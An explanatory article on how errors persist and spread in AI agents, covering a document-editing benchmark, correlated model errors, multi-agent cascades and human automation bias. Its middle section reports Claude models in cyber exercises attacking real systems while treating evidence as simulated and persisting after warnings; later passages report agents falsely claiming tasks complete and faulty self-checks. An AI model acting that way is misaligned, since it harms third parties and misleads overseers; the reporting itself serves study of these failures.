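An error can persist even if the model never sees its earlier messages. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft researchers published in April 2026, isolates this case. It covers documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, program code, crystallography and music notation.

Each editing task has an exact reverse. For example, a model might sort the sections of a report and record their original order in a separate file. It then gets a second instruction to restore the original order using that file. Afterward, a program compares the document's content with the original. If the model lost a paragraph while sorting, the reverse edit cannot bring it back.

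The test chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Each interaction runs in a fresh session where the model receives only the current files and the new instruction. Self-conditioning across edits is therefore impossible, and an error can reach a later edit only through the files.

The researchers tested 19 models. The three strongest (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of about 25% of the content by the end. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) gives a range of roughly 19–34% for strong models.

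GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. If each round trip had preserved 94.3% of the previous score, the score after ten would have been $0.943^{10}$, or about 56%, so the damage accumulated more slowly than it would have at that constant rate. In a test with 100 interactions, the score kept falling, to just under 60%, but the losses became smaller.

These figures show that errors last, because no later edit restores what an earlier one destroyed, but they don't show that a damaged document makes the next error more likely. Averaging easy documents with hard ones would hide such an effect, so it could still exist in some documents. About 8% of the worst-scoring edits had become impossible because earlier damage had removed something the instruction referred to.

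Most of the loss was sudden, although the average makes it look gradual. Models usually preserved a document almost perfectly for several round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for 80% or more of the total loss. Over 20 interactions, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one such drop, compared with 55% for GPT-5.4 and 96% for GPT-4o. Better models made about as many small errors as weaker ones, but their large failures came later and in fewer runs.

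Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. A bookkeeper would probably find an altered amount harder to spot than a missing one, because the list still has the right number of rows.

Larger documents degraded more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. The standard test also includes unrelated files, as a real work folder might, and removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

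### Tools and the Python exception

Giving the models tools to read files, write files and run code did not help. GPT-5.4 finished with 68.3% when it had tools, about 3 points lower than without them, and GPT-5.1 finished about 8 points lower.

Critics objected that these were the wrong tools. In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the commenter simonw pointed out that the scaffold had no command for replacing a specific passage. Modern coding agents have one, so they can change a sentence without copying the rest of the file. A model that reads a whole file and writes it out again could damage any line, whether or not it uses a tool.

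The models could still have written Python code to make precise replacements, as simonw acknowledged. Many of the benchmark's edits rearrange a whole document, for example by splitting it or sorting its entries, and replacing single passages would help less with those. Nobody in the discussion reported running the benchmark with better editing tools. The objection is a good reason not to apply the 25% figure to commercial coding agents, but it doesn't show how much better they would do.

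Microsoft's researchers acknowledge the limitation, describing the benchmark as a stress test with a simplified scaffold and little human checking. They expect checks and specialized tools to reduce the damage in real products.

Python code was the main exception, with an average loss of less than 1%. Models generally did better on code and other highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. This may be because developers can train models on code with automatic tests, which are harder to write for a recipe or a story. Another commenter, jonmoore, asked whether the benchmark's scoring of Python might explain part of the result. Either way, an agent's record on Python is not good evidence that it can safely edit a company's contracts.

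The final score on this test rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released about 16 months later. Models from the second half of 2026 may well lose less than these models did.

### A false premise that survives the evidence

An agent can also go wrong by interpreting new information in light of an earlier conclusion. Anthropic found a serious example in cybersecurity exercises during 2026. Its Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach the real internet, and they took harmful actions against real systems.

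In July, Anthropic explained that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise because the instructions described the environment as simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, the company revised this explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a way biased toward continuing the task and had been reckless about possible harm.

The most detailed evidence comes from a run of Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed each tool result on its own to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified new evidence as real at only about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation at 72% of its actions and did not address the question at the other 27%.

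This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model was free to ignore it. The original had also read instructions saying that everything was simulated, which gave it a legitimate reason to doubt realistic details, since test designers often make their exercises look real.

But the instructions cannot explain why the model's answers changed during the run. Investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to a harmful plan, it answered that they might up to 88% of the time. By action 250, that share had fallen to about 15%, although the instructions were the same and the model had seen more evidence that the system was real.

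Stronger evidence changed the model's statements more than its actions. When the model was about to commit to the plan, investigators added details suggesting that the system was real. The share of responses that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of cases, about as often as before. When investigators added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, but in 22% of those trials it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

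For this reason, "false belief" may be only part of the explanation. A model whose only problem was wrong information should change course when it gets better information. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs of doubt that did not appear in its written reasoning, but it considers that evidence inconclusive. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

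The model's own recent activity also made it less likely to stop. Investigators inserted a reminder that it should interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last item in the context, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". As in self-conditioning, the model's previous output influences what it does next, but here that output is a course of action rather than a wrong sum.

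The tendency has declined in newer models but has not disappeared. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Those models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result is hard to apply to real systems.

### Runs that end well or go badly wrong

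If one error makes later errors more likely, runs should tend to split into two groups. Some stay almost free of errors, while others go wrong and get steadily worse.

The DELEGATE-52 results fit this pattern. GPT-5.4 lost 28.5 points on average, and large failures accounted for about 81% of that loss, or 23 points. These failures occurred in 55% of runs, so affected runs lost an average of about 42 points to them. Smaller errors accounted for about 5 points per run. The average score of 71.5% may therefore be far from the score of most individual runs.

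The bad runs may have contained harder documents or edits, so this calculation does not establish that they derailed by chance. As earlier sections explained, repeated runs of the same task often all succeed or all fail because tasks differ in difficulty. A clearer test would repeat the same series of edits on the same document many times and check whether the scores form two groups.

Anthropic's replays come closer to that test because they restart one run from the same point. An internal research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real. In the original run, it wrongly concluded it was in a sealed replica. When investigators replayed this stage, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time, so the outcome was not fixed.

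The original run stopped its attack much later, after the model recognized the name of a real company. This was lucky, because in replays from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping the attack, half of such runs would end within about 120 actions. But if the model's decisions depend on one another, as the momentum effect suggests, some runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

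### What recovery requires

A simple model shows why the chance of recovery matters so much in long runs. Suppose an agent with a clean context makes an error with probability $q$ at each step, and an agent that has made an error fully recovers with probability $r$ at each step. Over a long run, the share of steps it spends in the damaged state is

$$\frac{q}{q+r}.$$

With $q = 0.02$ and $r = 0.2$, this is about 9%. If $r$ falls to 0.02, it rises to 50%, even though the agent makes its first mistake no sooner. Making recovery more likely can therefore help as much as preventing errors.

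An agent has to detect an error before it can recover from it, but the survey by Chen and colleagues reported that reviewing its own work without outside information is unreliable. Sinha and colleagues told their models to verify the previous total before each new addition. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

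An agent that notices an error must still correct it. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to train this skill by inserting artificial mistakes into worked solutions and teaching models to correct them. The training brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. When a model did catch its own error, it often repeated the mistake in the correction. The models' real errors differed from the artificial ones, which made the training less useful. This difference is also a reason to be cautious about experiments that measure recovery from inserted errors.

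Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning by showing the model only its most recent turns, so that older mistakes dropped out of the context. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. But an invoice agent that lost its early turns would also lose the purchase order. Deleting old turns also doesn't correct a total that is already wrong, even if every later step is correct, or repair a damaged file, which has to be restored from an undamaged copy.

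An agent that has followed a false premise may also need permission to give up. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, the model could end it without penalty by using a specific command and giving a valid reason. When the replay started at the point where the assigned target had gone offline, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time. When it started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, the model abandoned the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

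## Overreliance, and what happens when models trust other models' output

Most of an agent's errors do harm only when a person or another program uses the result. Relying on an output means using it without redoing the work behind it. Some reliance is necessary, because a bookkeeper who recalculated every payment would have no reason to run the invoice agent.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the error rate and the cost of an error. If a result is wrong with probability $e$, a check finds the error with probability $d$, and an undetected error costs $C$, the check saves $e \times d \times C$ on average. Suppose the invoice agent gets 2% of its payments wrong, a wrong payment costs €500 to fix, and the bookkeeper finds 90% of errors by comparing the draft with the invoice. Each comparison saves €9 on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than €9 of the bookkeeper's time.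 If a wrong payment cost only €10 to fix, each comparison would save 18 cents on average.

Reliance is appropriate when the amount of checking fits the output's error rate and the consequences of an error. Overreliance means accepting output with less checking than these justify. Underreliance means checking more than they justify, or discarding output that is good enough to use. These working definitions describe habits rather than outcomes, so a bookkeeper who approves an agent's drafts unread is overrelying on it even in a month when every draft is correct.

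Cascading overreliance has no settled definition, but here it means that each stage accepts an output because an earlier stage accepted it, so no stage checks it. For example, one agent might assume that an invoice is in US dollars. A second agent matches the amounts without looking at the currency, because the first has already identified it. The bookkeeper then approves the payment because the second agent found no differences. None of the three has checked the currency against the supplier's contract.

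### The damage from one unchecked error

A rough estimate of the damage multiplies four numbers:

$$D = e \times m \times u \times c$$

Here $D$ is the expected damage per output, $e$ is the error rate, $m$ is the share of errors that nobody catches, $u$ is the number of times people or programs later use the output, and $c$ is the damage from each use of a wrong output.

| Situation | $e$ | $m$ | $u$ | $c$ | $D$ |
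|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper checks every draft | 2% | 10% | 1 | €500 | €1 |
| The bookkeeper rarely checks | 2% | 90% | 1 | €500 | €9 |
| The result also feeds into 19 later invoices | 2% | 90% | 20 | €500 | €180 |
| The errors come to light only after a year | 2% | 90% | 20 | €800 | €288 |

The agent is equally accurate in every row. Overreliance raises the share of errors that people miss. It can also raise the number of later uses, because people copy a figure more freely when they consider it settled. The cost per use can rise too, because old errors are harder to undo. Overreliance doesn't change the agent's accuracy, so testing that accuracy won't reveal it.

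Multiplying averages gives only a rough figure. A quick check may catch absurd amounts and miss plausible ones, so the missed errors may cost less than the average error. The formula also has to include the cost of any errors that a wrong output causes in the agents that use it.

### Why a second model is a weaker check than it looks

Having a second model check the first catches fewer errors when the two tend to get the same cases wrong. Suppose each model gets 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. But if the second model misses 60% of the first one's errors, 6% of all cases get through with an error.

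Testing a checker on its own does not show how often it misses the mistakes of the model it checks. A checker that is wrong in 10% of all cases might be wrong in 60% of the cases where that model errs and in only 4.4% of the others. To find out, an engineer has to test the checker on the model's actual mistakes.

Two models' errors are correlated if they share them more often than chance would produce. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for correlated errors in the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answers to choose from,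 the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

These percentages leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so they don't measure the share of errors that a checker would miss. Some agreement above random choice is also to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and where the answer key itself is mistaken, two good models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Still, the gap is large enough that it is unsafe to assume errors are independent.

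Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. But more accurate models also agreed more, even after the team accounted for shared origins. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. A more accurate checker makes fewer errors, but when it and the model it checks are both wrong, they are more likely to agree, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error.

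Adding more models does not always help. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models it examined got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from 23% to 100%, so on some of these questions the models would have voted unanimously for the same wrong answer.

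The same problem can arise across unrelated companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not all be due to error. But if one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the other firms are less likely to correct the mistake than they would be if their rankings were independent.

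### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, because writing an answer key takes time. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this practice by treating a judge model's own answers as the key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often especially those from the same company, and underrated models more accurate than itself.

An invented example shows why. A judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and marks other models' answers correct when they match its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 55 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on 9 of those. The judge therefore marks 55 + 9 = 64 of the weaker model's answers correct, 4 too many. A stronger model gets 95 right, including the 80 the judge gets right, and shares 3 wrong answers with the judge. The judge marks 80 + 3 = 83 of the stronger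 model's answers correct, 12 too few, because it rejects 15 correct answers and accepts 3 wrong ones.

A judge with a reliable answer key avoids this problem but can still be wrong about why the agents failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models a team of agents' final response and the correct answer, and asked what had gone wrong. The judges disagreed about the details, so an engineer who uses one judge to decide which agent to repair may repair the wrong one.

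### Models that check their own work

When a model checks its own answer, its errors in checking are highly correlated with its errors in answering, which helps explain why self-review is unreliable without outside information. Research from 2026 shows the same weakness in agents.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail. One of those papers tested ten leading agents and found that generating several attempts at a task did not reliably improve the results. The agents often could not tell which of their attempts had succeeded, a problem called the verification gap. An agent may therefore have a high pass@k (at least one of its k attempts is usually right) and still submit a wrong answer.

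*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) recorded how often agents wrongly confirmed their own results during investigations. Gemini 3 Flash did this in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and GPT-OSS-120B did it in 94% and 50%. This gap is partly true by definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and then submits it has checked it badly. It is more surprising that half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained a faulty check.

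Self-checking may also fail more often near the end of a task. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) planted wrong numbers in a small model's solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. An error at the second step lowered accuracy by 15%, while an error at the fourth and last step lowered it by 52%. The paper concludes that the model becomes committed to its path and loses the ability to correct itself. A simpler explanation is that after an error in the last step, the model has no later steps in which to notice it. Either explanation would make it riskier to rely on the model to correct its own errors late in a task.

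### One false statement and four agents

Checking becomes harder when several agents pass work along, because each one usually receives only the previous agent's text. Suppose the company splits its invoice work among four agents, and an invoice for 10,000 Canadian dollars lists the amount as "$10,000".

| Agent | What it passes on |
|---|---|
| Reader | "The total is 10,000 dollars. The invoice does not say which dollars, but they are probably US dollars." |
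| Summarizer | "Total: 10,000 US dollars." |
| Planner | "Pay €9,000 on Friday. This uses up the supplier's budget, so postpone the next order." |
| Payer | Pays €9,000 and postpones the order. |

The correct amount was €6,500. The word "probably" disappears at the first handover because a summary is supposed to be short. The currency disappears at the second because the company pays in euros. The payer receives an amount and a date, with no sign of the earlier doubt, and carries out the plan correctly. Even if the reader's confidence was well calibrated, it can help the payer only if the messages include it.

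*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

### Planted errors in a finance pipeline

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how such errors travel through four agents that together write financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, which the other agents don't see. An analyst agent then calculates changes and ratios, a writer agent turns the numbers into a narrative, and a reviewer agent checks whether the text is consistent.

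In their example, the researcher reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was 71.2 billion dollars, when it was really 63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure. The writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, which gives the error a plausible cause. The reviewer approves the text because its parts agree with one another.

To measure the effect, they planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions, changing dollar amounts by 15–40%. After each stage, they tried to detect the errors by asking GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, to flag suspicious claims, and separately by running a program that compared the figures with the correct ones.

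| Output of | GPT-4o | Comparison with the correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In the final reports, 23.7% of the planted errors went undetected by either method. The largest drop came at the first handover, when raw figures turned into calculations. The reviewer made almost no difference.

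Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as agents transform them. This is plausible, but a detector also cannot flag a figure that a later agent has left out. In a second experiment with a different model, about 39% of the planted figures did not appear in the final report, even without any checks. Some of the decline in the table may therefore come from errors that disappeared.

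They also tested whether better models could catch the errors at the first stage, where detection should be easiest. Llama 3 70B found 51% of them, and the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87%. Wrong percentages were easier to catch than wrong dollar amounts, because changing a percentage by several points often made it absurd, while a cost that is 13% too high still looks normal for a large company. A model without the filings can judge only whether a figure is plausible, and the same is true of a person who receives only the finished report.

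The second experiment varied when a program checked the agents' figures against the correct ones. Without any check, 60.7% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when the program ran only after the last agent and 16.2% when it ran after every agent. The comparison is unfair because the final check could report errors but not send the text back for correction. The program also had the correct figures, which a company would first have to obtain from the filings. A more useful result is that the check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the errors, and adding the other two checks raised this to only 76.9%.

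### Errors that leave the trajectory unchanged

Engineers often look for signs of trouble in an agent's behavior, such as failed tool calls or unusually long runs. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how well such signs reveal bad input. They used 32 tasks with attached files from GAIA, a benchmark of web and file tasks. A team of specialized agents worked on each task with the original file contents and again with a planted fault, such as swapped table columns, noise in scanned text or a blurred image. They compared 614 pairs of runs across three models.

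| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequence of actions | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different sequence of actions | 40.3% | 39.9% |

The 15.3% are the most worrying cases for anyone who relies on the output. In one, both runs used the same agents and tools in the same order, but a watermark on the image caused the second run to omit some of the fractions it was supposed to list. Runs of this type typically used no more tokens than normal, so monitoring for tool failures, retries or high costs would not have detected them.

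The 40.3% would cause false alarms. When the experimenters put stray symbols into a spreadsheet's number cells, one run grew from three steps to nine but still reached the same answer. Monitoring behavior is therefore a poor substitute for checking the content.

Agents can also vary from run to run when the files contain no faults. The experimenters repeated clean runs of 20 tasks five times, and the typical pair of runs took exactly the same path, so ordinary variation cannot explain most of the changed paths. The exact percentages depend on this team of agents and the faults the experimenters chose.

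### How a false claim spreads through a team

In some teams, agents read one another's messages over several rounds, so a false claim can reach the same agent from several teammates. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Spark to Fire*, using six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. The teams had three or four members, and some included a reviewer. The researchers put one false but plausible notice, about a move to a new data source, into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. All of the agents did in five frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth.

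Xie's team describes the spread with an equation borrowed from models of epidemics. If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$, then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where the product runs over the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. The number $\beta$ is the chance that one message passes the claim on, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it again. In teams of five where everyone read everyone's messages, the best fit was $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$. An agent then adopts the claim with a probability of 37% if one colleague repeats it, and $1-0.63^4$, or 84%, if all four do.

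The equation counts four messages as four separate chances to pass the claim on, even when they all trace back to one mistaken source. Cascading overreliance can therefore look like agreement, even though three agents that repeat the first one's claim add no evidence for it.

The fitted numbers should be treated with caution because Xie's team obtained them by counting how often agents repeated a random codeword, which the agents had no reason to reject. The 100% figures are also probably too high for ordinary mistakes, because the false notice was part of an agent's instructions, which models are trained to follow. When the team inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, the claim rarely reached the final output, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did in 47% of runs. Claims that appeared to have official approval reached the final output far more often. Apparent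 approval seems to matter more than repetition alone, which fits the working definition of cascading overreliance.

Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it helped little. Averaged over plain and official-looking claims, self-review kept the false claim out of 32% of final outputs, while a separate program that checked individual claims as they passed between agents kept it out of 89–94%.

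### How team structure changes the results

These experiments planted errors on purpose, so they show how errors can spread but not whether teams make more errors overall. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave each team and each single agent the same total computing budget. The four types of team differed in how their agents communicated:

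- In independent teams, the agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them.
- In decentralized teams, the agents discussed the task with one another.
- In centralized teams, a lead agent divided the work and combined the results.
- Hybrid teams had a lead agent and also let the others talk to one another.

The table shows the change in success rate compared with a single agent on the two benchmarks with the largest effects.

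| Team | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | +57% | −70% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | +75% | −42% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | +81% | −50% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | +73% | −39% | 5.1 |

Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%). Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three actions. A team split these actions into separate jobs and spent much of its budget on messages.

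The last column estimates, from the tokens in the trajectories, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed 63% of the time, about 1.2 times the single-agent average of about 53%. The estimate also did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other differences between the systems. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the view that spreading errors explain why some teams do badly.

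*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) nevertheless quotes the 17.2 figure alongside a proof that a team of $n$ independent agents can fail at most $n$ times as often as one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested teams of at most four agents, so 17.2 would exceed this limit if it measured the same thing.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) worked with expert annotators on 150 trajectories to define 14 types of failure, then used these to label more than 1,600 trajectories from seven frameworks. In an earlier version of the data, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites, 42% of failures came from how people had specified the task or the agents' roles, 37% from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from missing or faulty verification.

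Weak checking was therefore the smallest of the three groups, though these shares count failures, not the damage they caused. A badly specified role can also lead to missing checks, for instance when nobody tells the reviewer to look at the source documents. Cemri's team argued that better models alone would not be enough, because an organization of capable members can still fail if it is poorly structured. Their evidence comes from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now well out of date. Newer models probably misread their roles less often, but a reviewer still can't check work against source documents it never receives.

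### When a team makes fewer errors

The financial analysis results show that teams can do better than a single agent. Much depends on the reviewer, whose effect can be calculated in the same way as a single agent's repair of its own errors. Suppose a task has four parts, each part is wrong 10% of the time, and the whole task fails if any error survives. It fails 34% of the time without a reviewer, 22% with one that fixes 40% of errors, and 10% with one that fixes 75%. Like *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the reviewer catches the same share everywhere. Correlated errors violate both assumptions. If all four agents misread the dollar sign in the same way, a reviewer that also misreads it catches none of their errors.

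Diversity therefore helps only if the agents make different mistakes. Using models from different companies makes this somewhat more likely, although Kim, Garg and colleagues found high agreement even between companies. Giving the agents different information may help more. For example, an agent that reads the supplier's contract can catch a currency error that several models would make if they read only the invoice.

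The agents also need to reach their conclusions before seeing each other's answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which criticism from the other agents suppressed one agent's correct view. Reid and colleagues call this tendency conformity bias and warn that it can turn several reviews into a false consensus.

A central reviewer can contain other agents' errors but also spread its own. In the two frameworks with a lead agent that Xie's team tested, a false claim reached only 10–16% of the agents when it started with an ordinary worker, but all of them when it started with the lead agent. The planning agent needs similar care. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that GPT-4o, as the planner, introduced errors in 11% of cases on an easy set of questions and in 40% on the hardest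 set. Teams without clear roles and checks did worse than one competent model. Structured handovers, which made each error traceable to an agent, reliably improved accuracy.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower the success rate once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. On software repairs where most models were already above that level, all four types of team did slightly worse than one agent. The threshold comes from models released in 2025 and teams with a fixed budget, so a company that can afford extra computation for a reviewer may still gain from one. But an invoice agent that already gets most payments right would probably benefit more from one check against the contract than from three more agents reading the same invoice.

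## When people accept an agent's output without enough checking

The last check on the work of a chain of agents is often a person. A bookkeeper can phone the supplier or look up the contract and catch an error that every model in the chain shares. But people check less carefully when a machine is usually right. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms decades before language models existed.

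### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. For example, a bookkeeper might notice the supplier's Canadian address but still accept the agent's answer that the currency is US dollars. Complacency is a related problem in which people stop watching a system closely because it has worked well so far, as when the bookkeeper doesn't look at the address at all.

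Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives an early account of this problem in industrial plants. Designers replace human operators because they consider them unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this leaves people with work they do badly. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

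Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without use and someone who has only been watching lacks a detailed picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would not have those skills.

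In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used the term "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead people to miss failures or make biased decisions. They called it "disuse" when people neglect automation that would have helped, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. It describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. The effect of effort matters for agents because approving a payment usually takes one click and correcting it takes several. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, so a figure from one setting may not hold in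 another.

### What agents add to the problem

While a chatbot gives its user one answer to judge, an agent produces a long record of tool calls, plans, reasoning and files, often faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user has to pursue their own goal, approve actions, judge results and foresee side effects, all at the same time. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

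Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

An agent's output often looks finished when it isn't. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 41% of whom had often seen agents report a task as complete while parts were missing or broken. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

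An agent may also act before anyone reviews its work. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so someone who reads every line would still miss it. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of their agents' actions. The invoice agent poses the same problem if it can edit the supplier list, because the draft that the bookkeeper approves doesn't include changes to bank accounts on that list.

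### How closely people look

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for routine commands that deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

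Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice a bad request, but didn't tell them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

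The testers worked in a practice environment where deleting a file did no harm, so developers may check commands more carefully when their own projects are at risk. The testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which it was about to turn on by default. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Even so, 17% is low for people who knew they were being evaluated.

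Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. This can work well for mistakes that are easy to undo, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent a payment.

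People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Among the developers in the survey who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is too close to count as a real difference. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents.

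The developers reported these habits themselves. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it is sensible, but 21% said they often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files with little checking, which is harder to defend.

### When a better agent does more unnoticed harm

Improving an agent can increase unnoticed harm if people check its output less, because that harm depends on both the error rate and the share of errors that the reviewer misses. For example, the company might replace its invoice agent with one that makes half as many errors, and the bookkeeper, who now rarely finds anything wrong, might start to skim.

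| | Old agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 invoices | 10 | 5 |
| Share the bookkeeper catches | 90% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 9 | 2.5 |
| Errors that slip through | 1 | 2.5 |

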